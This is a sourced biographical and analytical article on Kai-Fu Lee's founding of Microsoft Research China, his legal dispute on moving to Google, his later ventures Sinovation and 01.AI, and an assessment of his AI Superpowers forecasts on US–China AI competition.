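# Kai-Fu Lee: founding Microsoft Research China, 1998–2000, and later views on AI

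## How did Kai-Fu Lee come to found Microsoft's Beijing lab, and how was it staffed?

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese computer scientist, investor and author who set up Microsoft's research lab in Beijing in 1998 and ran it for its first two years. The lab was called Microsoft Research China and later renamed Microsoft Research Asia. Several of its early researchers went on to senior posts at Chinese technology companies. Lee later ran Google's business in China, then founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and the AI company 01.AI. He writes and speaks widely about how AI will affect work and relations between the United States and China.

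Lee was born in Taiwan in 1961, the youngest of seven children, and moved to the United States at 11 to live with his oldest brother, according to a 2006 profile in Rediff. He earned his first degree at Columbia University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. His 1988 thesis described Sphinx, a speech recognition program.

### Sphinx and learning from data

Sphinx turned speech into text. Microsoft later described it as the first system to do this with continuous speech, without pauses between words, and for speakers whose voices it had not been trained on. *Business Week* named it the most important scientific innovation of 1988. Its method rested on the same principle as the AI systems that Lee now builds and writes about.

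Many earlier recognisers relied on rules that experts wrote by hand, describing what each speech sound looks like in a recording. A statistical recogniser gets its knowledge from examples. Its builders collect recordings of many people reading known sentences, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until the recorded sounds come out as probable, given the sentences that the people read. From text, the builders also estimate how often one word follows another. Given a new recording A, the program then searches for the sequence of words W that is most probable. By Bayes' rule, that is the sequence for which this product is largest:

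P(A | W) × P(W)

P(A | W) is the probability of hearing this sound if the speaker had said those words. P(W) is the probability of anyone saying those words at all, and it comes from a part of the program called the language model. When a customer asks for ice cream, the sound fits "I scream" about equally well, so the program uses P(W) to choose between them. Researchers at IBM had worked on this statistical approach since the 1970s. Lee's thesis showed that it could work for unfamiliar speakers with a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

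A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It is a distant descendant of P(W). The language models of the 1980s mostly counted short runs of words. A large language model uses a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word from the thousands of words before it. Both kinds of model get their numbers from data instead of relying on handwritten rules of the language.

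After a short time on the Carnegie Mellon faculty, Lee spent six years at Apple, where his group developed the QuickTime video software and the PlainTalk speech software. He then moved to Silicon Graphics (SGI), a maker of graphics computers, and became president of its Cosmo Software unit, which made 3-D and multimedia software for the web.

### How Microsoft found him

Cosmo did badly. The fullest account of what happened next is Wang (2016), *The Whampoa Academy of China’s Internet*, a long feature for the Chinese magazine *People* based on interviews with Lee and many of his early colleagues. They were recalling events from about 18 years earlier, and they had taken the job and mostly prospered, so the tone is warm and the dialogue is probably tidier than it was at the time. Lee told the magazine that Cosmo's products were too far ahead of any market, and that by the spring of 1998 he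 was rushing around trying to sell the unit. He had hoped its software would end up in Windows. Microsoft did not want the business, but it was planning a laboratory in China and wanted someone to run it who understood the science and had also managed people.

Intel wanted a Chinese research lab too, and a headhunter called Lee about it. Lee believed at the time that Microsoft and Intel would monopolise the future of computing. Of the two, he preferred Microsoft, because his time at SGI had put him off hardware makers. He also had older reasons to think a lab in China could succeed. At Carnegie Mellon, a classmate from the mainland had told him that students in China still wrote their programs on paper. A friend at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described colleagues entering sound samples by hand, 16,000 for each second of speech. Lee concluded that China had smart, diligent people who lacked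 the right equipment and setting.

Microsoft (1998) announced Lee's appointment as "director of advanced interactive systems" on 9 July, without mentioning China. Wang and Rediff both say Microsoft approached him because of the China lab, so the title looks like a placeholder for a plan the company was not ready to make public.

### Why Microsoft wanted a lab in Beijing

Microsoft founded its research division in 1991 to do basic research, which aims to advance a field over five to ten years or more rather than finish a particular product. Nathan Myhrvold, the company's chief technology officer, had raised the idea of labs abroad in his original memo to the board. Rick Rashid, who ran the division, resisted because he wanted one working lab before he tried two or three, he told Knies in *The Meteoric Rise of Microsoft Research*. He changed his mind in 1996, when his researchers wrote roughly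 a fifth of the papers at SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics. He said there were "significant talent pools" elsewhere that the company needed to tap. Microsoft opened a lab in Cambridge, England, in 1997, and its next one in China.

*Guanxi (The Art of Relationships)*, Buderi and Huang's book-length history of the lab, traces the lab to a Myhrvold memo and starts its chapter on the founding in the autumn of 1997. According to a popular story, Bill Gates gave a speech at Tsinghua University in Beijing, felt the students' enthusiasm, and decided on the flight home to build a lab in China. Wang repeats this only as a popular saying, and it is best treated as hearsay. Even if it is true, Gates's managers had already been discussing foreign labs for some time, so the speech could explain at most the choice of China.

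Talent was the main attraction. In a feature on 5 November, Microsoft (1998) counted more than 3,500 "top" computer scientists and doctoral students at Tsinghua University, Peking University and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Gates spoke of China's "deep pool of intellectual talent", a phrase quoted in *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* (Weise, 2024). Hsiao-Wuen Hon, a speech researcher who helped with the early recruiting and later headed the lab, admitted in an interview quoted in Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10, Looks to Innovate in Multimedia, Cloud Computing* that China plainly produced many engineers, but nobody at Microsoft really knew whether they could do world-class research.

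China's growing PC market was the other attraction. People in mainland China bought more than 1.5 million PCs in the first half of 1998, and forecasters expected shipments of 8.3 million in 2000. But typing Chinese was difficult because the written language has thousands of characters, far more than a keyboard has keys. A common method is to type the sound of a word in Latin letters (pinyin) and then pick the right character from a list of those that sound the same, which is slow. Lee thought combining speech, pen and new input devices could help. He argued that researchers living in China would understand its users better and could have the technology ready "during, not after" the market's expansion.

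Lee chose Beijing, which had more of the leading universities and was closer to the ministries. Some people at Microsoft had favoured Shanghai for its business culture. Rediff reports that he had three aims for the lab: to produce research that would feed into products, to reach graduates whom no foreign rival was yet recruiting, and to improve the training of computer scientists in China generally. The last aim was partly self-interested, because Microsoft had to convince university heads and officials that it was not simply taking their best students.

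Microsoft (1998) announced the lab in Beijing on 4 November, with a planned investment of $80 million over six years. The lab had five employees and was to grow to 100 "over the next few years". Later accounts give the date as 5 or 15 November and the headcount as six, but the company's own figures from that week seem more reliable. Spread evenly, the investment came to about $13 million a year, a large sum for a lab of 100 people in Beijing at the time. It was also useful for public relations. Wang reports that a local agency told Lee to stress the $80 million whenever he invited officials, as proof of commitment, and to call the lab a "research institute" in Chinese because that sounded grander than "lab". More than 300 guests came to the opening ceremony, including 29 government officials and at least 100 journalists.

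### The first hires

Lee still had to staff the lab. Managers at Microsoft's headquarters had considered sending researchers from the United States and Europe, but doubted that those researchers could work efficiently in Beijing. The managers also doubted that they would find excellent people already living there. Lee decided that Chinese scientists with careers abroad would lead the groups, and new PhDs from Chinese universities would fill them.

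Most of the scientists he approached abroad turned him down. The reply he remembered most often began, "You are Taiwanese. What do you know?" They told him they would not have gone to America to do research if the mainland had been a good place for it. They had reason to say this, because before 2000, by Wang's count, scholars in China published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional body, under half a percent of the total.

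Ya-Qin Zhang changed this. He was 32, ran a laboratory at Sarnoff, a research company in New Jersey, and had become the youngest fellow in the history of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Several people had recommended him, and Lee wanted him as chief scientist and deputy head, partly because his name would attract others. Lee had no connection to him, so he telephoned him directly. Zhang asked whether one could really do research in China. Lee answered that they would be starting something like a company, and making history. Zhang accepted quickly. He recalled that his wife found it hard to understand why anyone would give up a comfortable life for this.

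The news travelled fast among Chinese researchers in America, and Ya-Qin Zhang did much of the recruiting that followed:

- Shipeng Li worked in his laboratory at Sarnoff. Ya-Qin Zhang described the opportunity to friends at his house on Christmas Day 1998, and Li followed him about a month after he started in Beijing.
- Hong-Jiang Zhang, a specialist in searching and indexing video at Hewlett-Packard in California, had earlier warned Ya-Qin Zhang to think carefully before going back. He suspected that the lab might be a political gift from Gates to the Chinese government, and he was not sure that China had students who could work to his standard. Ya-Qin Zhang visited him at home and talked him round over wine. On a last visit to Beijing in March 1999, Hong-Jiang Zhang watched a sandstorm darken the sky over lunch, and kept this from his wife. He sold his house and moved the family into a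 flat a quarter of the size, telling his parents that they would return in two years.
- Yizhao Zhang, an MIT graduate, left a Silicon Valley start-up a few months later, tired of lunches at which colleagues talked about shares and property.

Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang in Chinese) was already a computer vision researcher at Microsoft's headquarters when he moved to Beijing in January 1999. He then persuaded a reluctant Baining Guo to leave Intel and join the lab. Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, written for the lab's twentieth anniversary in 2018, describes Shum and Guo as founders and does not mention Lee. That is generous, since Microsoft named Lee as head of the lab at the 1998 announcement, but it does reflect how the lab recruited people. Lee made the critical call to Ya-Qin Zhang, and after that much of the persuading happened between friends.

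### New PhDs, and how to write a paper

Shum and Ya-Qin Zhang met by chance at the airport in Tokyo and reached Beijing at the same time. The next morning Lee took them both for a haircut and then straight to the lab's offices in the Sigma Building in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, where dozens of PhDs from China's leading universities were waiting for interviews. According to Wang, Lee thought a team of 20 outstanding Chinese researchers could do what three American geniuses could not.

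Lee adapted his pitch to each recruit. Xin Tong of Tsinghua University had a postdoctoral place waiting in Canada, so Lee phoned him at his laboratory and suggested he spend two years in Beijing first, saying he would have plenty of chances to go abroad later. Haifeng Wang of the Harbin Institute of Technology wanted to make things that Chinese people would use, so Lee pointed out how many people used Windows and Office. When Haifeng Wang asked at his interview who else at the lab worked on natural language, his field, he was told that nobody did but that he could work with Lee, the head of the lab. Lee did later derive formulas with him at a whiteboard. Others gave up secure university posts, including Ming Zhou, who had taught at Tsinghua for eight years. The lab also recruited Changning Huang, a retired Tsinghua professor in his sixties whom everyone there called Tom.

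These recruits were technically strong but could not write a paper that an international conference would accept. Shum read their theses and told Hong-Jiang Zhang on his first day that he had wanted to cry, because the students were so good and the papers so poor. The typical draft opened with a long passage that never reached the main point, neglected analysis of the experimental results, and had many misspelt English words.

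A single paper often went through dozens of revisions, and Shum's wife helped correct the English. Hong-Jiang Zhang met each of his researchers weekly, and they dreaded the meetings. He once lost his temper with a student who had accepted all of his corrections in Word without reading them. Ya-Qin Zhang added a rule that staff could publish only in the top five international conferences and journals, and he discouraged them from competing for Chinese prizes. He feared that they would otherwise pick up the habits of Chinese universities, where evaluators counted papers and so encouraged researchers to produce many second-rate ones. At the lab, scientists who knew the work in detail judged it, so a researcher could go two or three years with only one good paper. Money also helped. One researcher recalled asking Lee for eight new machines and getting his approval on the spot, while a former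 classmate who was a professor in Hong Kong had waited half a year for a grant to buy one.

By the first anniversary party in late 1999, nearly 20 scientists had come back from abroad. Lee headed the speech group, Hong-Jiang Zhang the multimedia group, and Shum the graphics and imaging group, while Ya-Qin Zhang served as Lee's deputy. Some American management practices did not carry over smoothly. Rediff reports that many recruits were used to explicit instructions and found it hard to challenge a boss or start work without being told what to do.

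### What the lab had produced when Lee left

In the summer of 2000, Microsoft promoted Lee to vice president and called him back to its headquarters in Redmond, and Ya-Qin Zhang took over the lab. Buderi and Huang date the change to August. Lee said goodbye in an email in Chinese. The journalist Ling Zhijun, who spent 16 months interviewing at the lab for a book, found that it was the only one of Lee's emails he read that was in Chinese.

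The lab produced only a few results in those two years. In 2000, Shum's group had its first paper accepted at SIGGRAPH, a conference where scholars from mainland China had rarely appeared. Hong-Jiang Zhang's group had its first success at the ACM's multimedia conference the same year.

The work on typing Chinese was closer to Lee's own field. Converting a whole sentence of pinyin at once is nearly the same problem Sphinx dealt with, except that the input is typed syllables instead of sound. Many character sequences fit what the user typed, and a language model picks the most likely one. Wang reports, without giving figures, that the lab's improvements cut the error rate for whole sentences and made touch typing faster. Lee told Gates that if the speed of Chinese input doubled, users in China would save a billion hours for every two hours they worked, but this was a hypothetical calculation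 and not a measured result.

The achievements that made the lab famous came under Lee's successors. Seven of its papers appeared at SIGGRAPH in 2003, tying it with MIT for the most, and nine in 2005, about a tenth of the conference's papers. By the fifth anniversary, according to Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003), the lab had 150 researchers and more than 750 published papers, and 72 of its technologies had gone into Microsoft products. One was a Windows feature that could cut 40 minutes of home video down to the best five. Although researchers had supposedly been free to look five to ten years ahead, the lab also deliberately pursued product work, keeping a team of developers to find out what product groups needed and build prototypes for them. In 2004, Wang writes, *MIT Technology Review* called the lab the hottest in the world.

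How much credit Lee deserves for this is a matter of judgement. He was not involved in running the lab day to day when those papers appeared. But Ya-Qin Zhang and then Shum, who ran it between 2000 and 2007, had both joined within three months of the announcement, and the researchers whose work the conferences were now accepting included the recruits who had needed dozens of drafts in 1999. Hiring seems to have been his main contribution. The lab also had advantages that no head could have created, above all Microsoft's money and its prestige among Chinese graduates at a time when local technology companies were small.

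That advantage faded as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent became able, by about 2010, to offer ambitious engineers more influence over what people in China used, and many of the early staff left for Chinese companies. By 2016 Ya-Qin Zhang was president of Baidu and Hong-Jiang Zhang was chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, while Jian Wang, who had come to the lab from Zhejiang University to work on Chinese input, had built Alibaba's cloud business. Wang reports that by that year the lab had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom worked at large Chinese technology companies, and that more than 100 people were teaching at leading Chinese universities. In 2018 Microsoft Research put the total at around 7,000 alumni. No count supports Guo's remark in the same account that "some say" over half of China's technology leaders came from the lab.

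The lab still exists in 2026, though less of it is in China. Reuters reported in August (*Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, in The Standard) that Microsoft had considered closing the lab as American export controls tightened, but decided instead to move some of its best people abroad. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* now lists sites in Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong alongside Beijing and Shanghai.

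## What did Lee do after leaving Beijing, and what interests does he speak from?

In Redmond, Lee ran the Natural Interactive Services Division, which turned speech and language research into products. His teams built server software and language features that went into Office, according to Xconomy's *Kai-Fu Lee, Founder of Microsoft’s China Research Lab, Quits Google*. He also helped develop Microsoft's MSN search, including desktop search software that rivalled Google's, according to Taipei Times (2005).

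He also stayed involved with China and grew unhappy with Microsoft's business there. CBS News' *Microsoft Ire Replayed In Court* reports his later testimony that he had written in a memo to another executive that he was "deeply disappointed at our incompetence in China". He said more than 20 Microsoft business groups operated there almost independently. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, had promised in 2002 to outsource $100 million of work to China, and Lee said Microsoft put him in charge of this only after it was clearly failing to deliver. A spokeswoman could not confirm his numbers. Ballmer testified that the company had found a "secret sauce" for China through trial and error. Lee had an obvious reason to tell the story this way in court, but he wrote the memo while he still worked for Microsoft.

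### The move to Google

In May 2005 Lee learned that Google was planning a research centre in China and emailed its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, to say he was interested. He described his work at Microsoft as "very related to Google", a phrase that Microsoft's lawyers later read out in court. Google offered him a $2.5 million signing bonus, another $1.5 million after a year, and stock worth more than $5 million, according to Rediff. Reuters put the whole package above $10 million. Google also promised to defend Lee, and to pay him for 12 months if a court kept him from working, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Google drama glamorous not unexpected*.

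Google announced the hire on 19 July, and Microsoft announced its lawsuit the same day. Microsoft (2005) accused Lee of an "egregious violation" of the non-compete agreement he had signed in 2000, when he became a vice president. For one year after he left, the agreement barred him only from work that competed with what he had done at Microsoft or had confidential knowledge of.

On 28 July Judge Steven Gonzalez of the Superior Court in King County, Washington, issued a temporary order. It barred Lee from doing anything that competed with his old work at Microsoft and from sharing trade secrets (Nagel, 2005, *Microsoft Wins First Scrimmage Against Google in Employee Lawsuit*). Google replied that it had never intended him to do such work. The lawyers then questioned 14 witnesses under oath, including both companies' chief executives, before a hearing on 6 and 7 September.

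The hearing is remembered mostly for accounts of Microsoft executives losing their tempers. Lee testified that Bill Gates had yelled at him and complained, with obscenities, about how the Chinese people and then the Chinese government had treated Microsoft. The company said that Gates "adamantly denies ever making such a comment". According to court papers, Ballmer also threw a chair and vowed to "kill" Google when an employee left to work there. Ballmer called this description a "gross exaggeration". Reuters linked the incident to Lee's departure, but CBS News says it concerned someone else.

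Gonzalez ruled on 13 September. IT World Canada's *Microsoft loses bid to block Kai-Fu Lee from working* gives the terms, which were to hold until a trial in January 2006:

- Lee could set up the Google centre and staff it. That included finding premises, hiring engineers and administrators, meeting officials and professors, and giving Google "general, non-technical advice" on doing business in China.
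- He could not work on search, natural language processing or speech technology. He could not set the centre's budget or pay levels, or decide what research it would do. He also could not recruit from Microsoft or use its confidential information.

Both companies declared victory. China Daily's *Ex-Microsoft Executive Can Recruit for Google* (2005) quotes a Microsoft vice president as saying the ruling had reduced Lee to "a HR manager and site manager", and Lee as saying he had "the green light to do what I wanted to do". The ruling probably gave Google what it most needed that autumn. Companies in China recruit students in the autumn for jobs that start the next summer, according to The Seattle Times' *Judge rules former Microsoft executive Lee can recruit for Google*, so a full ban would have delayed Google's student recruitment by a year. Microsoft had also argued that Lee was its public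 face in China, but the judge found that his contract gave the company no control over his public image, and that his duty of confidentiality for the 1998–99 work in Beijing had expired in 2001, according to Whalen (2005), in *Noncompetition agreement valid Microsoft Corp v Kaifu Lee and Google Inc*.

The findings about Lee's own conduct were less favorable. Judge Gonzalez wrote that Lee "misled Microsoft about his intention to return" from a sabbatical, kept his access to company information after deciding to leave, and began helping Google while Microsoft still employed him. InformationWeek's *Microsoft Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Google, Kai-Fu Lee* quotes the passage. These findings were preliminary and no trial tested them, but Gonzalez had heard Lee testify before making them.

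Part of that help was a 23-page paper, "Making It in China", which Lee had written for Microsoft in 2003 and sent to Google in May 2005. Microsoft's lawyer said Lee had removed a "confidential" notice and edited parts of the text. Lee said the edits took out anything confidential. Internet News' *Arguments End in Microsoft vs. Google* reported that Google called most of the paper old and generic, and said it had already appeared all over the web. Xconomy's *Google in China* (2010) summarises the contents, which read like sensible general advice: build trust, commit for the long term, promote local managers and keep publicity low. Lee sent the paper to the journalist Robert Buderi the same day he sent it to Google, so he evidently did not treat it as a secret. The judge's objection was narrower, that Lee had confused his discretion to share Microsoft's information for Microsoft's benefit with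 discretion to share it for his own.

Microsoft (2005) offered to settle if Google accepted the injunction's exact terms until 18 July 2006. Google had meanwhile sued in California, where non-compete agreements are hard to enforce. In its federal brief, Microsoft (2005) called this forum shopping because Lee's contract specified Washington law. Microsoft, Google and Lee announced a settlement on 22 December 2005 and kept its terms confidential.

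### Google China, 2005–2009

Google wanted Lee mainly for his ability to hire. Biggs's *E-mails reveal dearth of talent* quotes an email from Alan Eustace, a Google vice president: "I have pursued him very hard because he has incredible hiring ability." Lee planned to staff the centre much as he had staffed Microsoft's lab. He would bring 10 to 15 senior Google engineers from the United States to lead new graduates, because local people were "largely" not ready for the senior jobs. He expected a company like Google to hire 50 people in the first year and 200 in the second.

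Lee easily met the first-year hiring target. He toured 25 universities in three weeks that autumn to promote a self-help book for students, and touts sold tickets to his free talks for up to $55. Google's Beijing office received about 10,000 CVs in two months. By mid-2006 he had hired more than 50 people and expected to double that number.

Winning users from Baidu, the Chinese company that led the search market, was harder. "I think any leadership they have today will not be sustainable technically," Lee wrote to a Google colleague in 2005. He attributed much of Baidu's strength to its government contacts and advised Google to become a "'friendly' multinational". Baidu kept its lead for longer than he expected. By the end of 2009, common industry estimates gave it nearly 60% of the Chinese search market and Google about a third. Estimates for 2005 varied widely, partly because some counted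 users and others revenue, so it is hard to say how much of that third Google gained under Lee.

In January 2006 Google launched google.cn, a version of its search engine that obeyed Chinese censorship. Thompson (2006) reported in The New York Times that it left out sites about the banned Falun Gong movement, free speech in China and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Google told Congress that self-censorship conflicted with its basic values, but that the site would make a "meaningful – though imperfect – contribution" to access to information. When Lee spoke at Berkeley and Stanford that February, students and others pressed him about this. He declined to comment and referred to the company's testimony, although he spoke freely to Thompson about his idealism and Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil". His refusal was consistent with his own paper, which listed "dwelling on controversial issues"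 among the ways to lose trust in China.

Lee resigned in early September 2009. The following January, Google disclosed a serious cyberattack from China and said it would stop censoring its results there. In March 2010 it closed google.cn and redirected visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Xconomy judged that Google had broken three of the six rules in Lee's paper, "for what may be very good reasons". Because Lee had already left, the withdrawal is weak evidence about how well he managed. But it suggests that the good relations with officials he had spent years building could not settle a dispute over censorship.

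### Sinovation Ventures

Days after resigning, Lee announced a $115 million fund called Innovation Works, which took the English name Sinovation Ventures in 2016. At first it focused more on building start-ups than on investing in them. It planned to hire 100 to 150 engineers, develop and test their ideas, find an executive to lead each promising venture, and spin off companies after about a year. Lee said that companies that then failed to raise venture capital would not survive.

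Sinovation gradually became a more conventional technology investor. *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), a sceptical article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that supporting each company so closely took too much effort to work at a larger scale. It also puts the money raised in 2009 at only $15 million, though reports at the time gave the higher figure. In 2016 Sinovation opened an AI institute headed by Lee and completed two funds, one of $300 million and one of 2.5 billion yuan. Huxiu reports that the firm managed more than 8 billion yuan that year and about 15 billion, or roughly $2.2 billion, by 2019.

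Sinovation opened a Silicon Valley office in 2013 to invest in American start-ups but closed it in 2019, saying the trade war had made such deals difficult. By 2022 the firm managed about $3 billion.

### 01.AI and the retreat from building models

Lee founded 01.AI in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, to build large language models. That November the company released Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yi-34B was open-weight, meaning that 01.AI published those parameters so that anyone could run or adapt the model. It used essentially the same architecture as Llama, Meta's open-weight model, but 01.AI trained it from scratch. For a time it led a widely used ranking of open base models, ahead of a version of Llama twice its size. Investors already valued the company at more than $1 billion.

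Lee described the company's moat as its ability to build models, the infrastructure to run them and the applications on top. Huxiu reports that in early 2025 the company handed most of its model-training and infrastructure staff to Alibaba. A third of the desks were empty, and Lee asked the remaining employees to at least smile at him in the corridor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that Lee conceded the race to build AI models after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. But Zhang Liu (张留, 2026), in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, dates the change of strategy to late 2024, before the DeepSeek model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Lee calls the change a commercial judgement. He told Song (宋, 2026), in *对话李开复*, that building the underlying models was a war of resources, and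 that his company had asked how much money it would need to come first and how likely it was to succeed.

Lee now wants 01.AI to be China's Palantir, after the American company that combines an organisation's scattered data and helps it make decisions. He compares a language model to a very clever new graduate who knows nothing about the company they have just joined. 01.AI therefore first maps the customer's business, recording who reports to whom, which data matter and who makes which decisions, and then connects a model to the map. The company now adapts other Chinese developers' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, and in September 2026 it shut its public service for trying and using models, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026).

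Lee does much of the selling. He told Song that he had met more than 100 chief executives in a year and that 10 to 15% of his approaches led to a deal. By his account, orders came to about 500 million yuan ($70 million) in 2025 and had passed 1.5 billion by May 2026. Audited revenue for 2025 was half that year's orders. Huxiu doubts that the business can grow without Lee's personal reputation, and notes that older Chinese AI companies lost money for years on custom projects for large clients. One of them, SenseTime, had a net loss of 4.31 billion yuan on revenue of 3.77 billion in 2024.

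01.AI plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027. Before then, it has to unwind the offshore companies through which investors hold their stakes, and it wants to raise another round of funding, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's (信報財經新聞) *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*. On 28 October 2026 it signed an agreement with state-backed investors in Hangzhou, who are putting in hundreds of millions of yuan. It is moving its headquarters from Beijing to Hangzhou's Linping district. Lee told Zhang Liu that to list the next year, the company needed a city that understood and supported it.

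### Which of his claims he has a stake in

Lee is chief executive of 01.AI and chairman of Sinovation, so he stands to gain if people believe several of his public claims. This is a good reason to check them, but it does not show that they are wrong.

Lee's views match his business interests most clearly on where the money in AI will go. He told Zhang Liu in November 2026 that within three years Silicon Valley's AI application companies would probably be worth more in total than the companies that make the underlying models. His company, 01.AI, now sells applications. When it was training its own models, he presented them as part of its advantage, so his opinion has changed along with his business. He may well have changed his mind before he changed the business, though, because giving up the models was costly and rather embarrassing.

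Lee also has several interests in how people see Chinese AI. Sinovation raised a $500 million fund in 2018, the year he published *AI Superpowers*, and a book about China's strength in AI was good advertising for a fund that invests in it. 01.AI now relies on Chinese open-weight models, so he benefits if customers believe those models are good enough and will stay freely available. In September 2026 he told a trade fair that this was the best time for Chinese AI companies to expand abroad, according to Guandian New Media's (观点新媒体) *李开复：现在是中国AI企业出海最好时机 AI应用不能只是摆盆景* (2026). About half of 01.AI's revenue already comes from outside China. The Hangzhou investment gives him another reason to be careful about criticising Chinese policy.

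Lee also urges governments to seek "sovereign AI", meaning AI they control themselves, and his company 01.AI sells it to them. He sits on Kazakhstan's national AI council while 01.AI helps build the country's systems.

Lee told Song that companies no longer need middle managers who only pass information along. He was also promoting "Kaifu AI", an assistant that reads a company's meetings, identifies its key people and warns the boss who may be about to resign. He tells chief executives that they must use AI to crush their competitors or be crushed themselves, which is plainly a sales pitch. His broader warnings about job losses are harder to dismiss as marketing for 01.AI because he was making them years before it existed, although Sinovation was already investing in AI by then.

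## What has Lee said about US–China competition in AI, and how has it held up?

Lee's best-known claims about the two countries come from *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, when Sinovation invested almost entirely in China. He predicted that China would "soon match or even overtake the United States in developing and deploying" AI. Eight years later, Chinese companies are very good at putting AI to use and their models are close behind, but American companies still build the most capable models, largely because AI research did not slow down in the way Lee's argument required.

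### The argument of *AI Superpowers*

Lee started from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. He considered it the only true breakthrough in AI's 60-year history. Lee (2018) explained in *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, that it also had narrow limits. AlphaGo could beat the world's best Go players but could not play chess, and a program trained to approve loans could not decide how to invest money. He saw no known engineering path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

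If no second breakthrough was coming soon, the hard research was mostly done, and companies could get on with applying deep learning to one task after another. Lee called this a move from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, and compared it to the period when people were finding uses for electricity. A few brilliant researchers would matter less in such a period. He thought four other things would matter more, and that China was strong in all of them:

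- Data: a program that recognises faces or approves loans gets better with more examples. In a talk that autumn, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* (2018), Lee estimated that a Chinese company would have three to four times as many users as its American equivalent. It would also learn three to four times as much about each of them, because people in China did nearly everything on their phones. Multiplied together, that is roughly ten times the data.
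- Engineers: Lee accepted that among the thousand or so top experts, Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one. Among the top hundred thousand he thought China had more people, and among the top million many more. Those larger groups were good enough to build products with methods that already existed.
- Entrepreneurs: Chinese founders had survived a market where rivals copied everything, so they protected themselves with expensive practical work that was hard to copy. Lee's example was Dianping, a reviews site that built its own payment system and a fleet of scooter riders to deliver food. Its American counterpart Yelp tried delivery, relied mostly on the restaurants to do it, and went back to reviews.
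- Government: the book calls China's system of state support for start-ups "highly inefficient and extraordinarily effective", a phrase quoted by McGregor, in *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’*. Lee told the Council that Beijing's plans mattered more for the tone they set than for the money. After the national AI plan of July 2017, banks became readier to buy AI software, and companies that Sinovation had funded sold more of it.

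Lee was more cautious in person than the book's reputation suggests. He told the Council that his premise, that no successor to deep learning was on its way, "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one appeared. He said China was already ahead in making money from AI but "substantially behind" in the technology.

### The four waves

Lee sorted the uses of AI into four waves that overlap in time and scored the two countries in each. The table gives China's share first. Brown (2021) sets out the five-year forecasts and Lee's reasons for them in *The Four Waves Of AI*.

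| Wave | What it does | 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Learns from clicks and purchases which adverts, articles or videos to show | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Finds patterns in records that companies already keep, such as past loans and repayments | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception AI | Uses cameras, microphones and other sensors, for example to recognise faces and speech | 60–40 | 80–20 |
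| Autonomous AI | Moves around and handles objects, as driverless cars and robots do | 10–90 | 50–50 |

Lee expected American companies to keep a large lead in business AI because they stored their data in more standard ways. His scores are his own judgements and have no defined unit, so a forecast such as 60–40 is very hard to prove wrong.

Autonomous AI is the easiest wave to test, because Lee expected the biggest change there and taxi rides can be counted. In 2023 Baidu reported about three million robotaxi rides in Chinese cities, and Waymo, Google's sister company, reported about 700,000 in the United States. All of Waymo's rides were fully driverless, while many of Baidu's still had a safety operator on board. Waymo's main American rival, Cruise, lost its California permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. For cars, Lee's 50–50 forecast was about right, or slightly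 generous to China, and much better than assuming the 2018 balance would last. His forecast for robots in the same wave did less well. Lee had invested in machines that picked fruit and washed dishes, and in 2023 they were still rare in both countries.

### Where the argument went wrong

The most detailed criticism came in November 2018 in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a *Foreign Affairs* article by the researchers Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding. They admired much of the book, including its account of China's technology companies, but thought its central claim about China's advantage was the weakest part.

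Critics agreed that China had more data but doubted that this would help as much as Lee supposed. He had called China the "Saudi Arabia of data", but data is less versatile than oil, because a dataset mostly helps with questions about that same data. Records of what Chinese readers click on help predict what they will click on next, but are not much use for the military applications that worry governments. Even a single company may not be able to share data easily between departments. People at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, said it struggled to combine what its own departments collected.

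By 2023, TikTok, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 150 million users in the United States, which is good evidence for Lee's view that Chinese companies would excel at internet AI. But a recommendation system learns what Americans like mainly from data on how Americans use it, so ByteDance's engineers and its experience at home probably helped more than China's store of data did.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also disputed the idea that AI had advanced through a single breakthrough. They argued that deep learning had grown out of many small and medium-sized innovations and that more were still arriving, so laboratories doing fundamental research would keep pulling ahead of companies that only applied its results. This was the more damaging objection, and events supported it. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in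 2017, a year before the book came out.

Large language models undid two of Lee's assumptions. One model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, so AI no longer has to master one domain at a time. And developers train these models largely on text from the public web, so having more people who pay by phone doesn't give a country an advantage. Developers most need computing power, along with researchers who know how to use it. Lee had treated computing power as a threshold that both countries would pass, after which data would decide the result. In January 2026 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Foreign Affairs that American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%.

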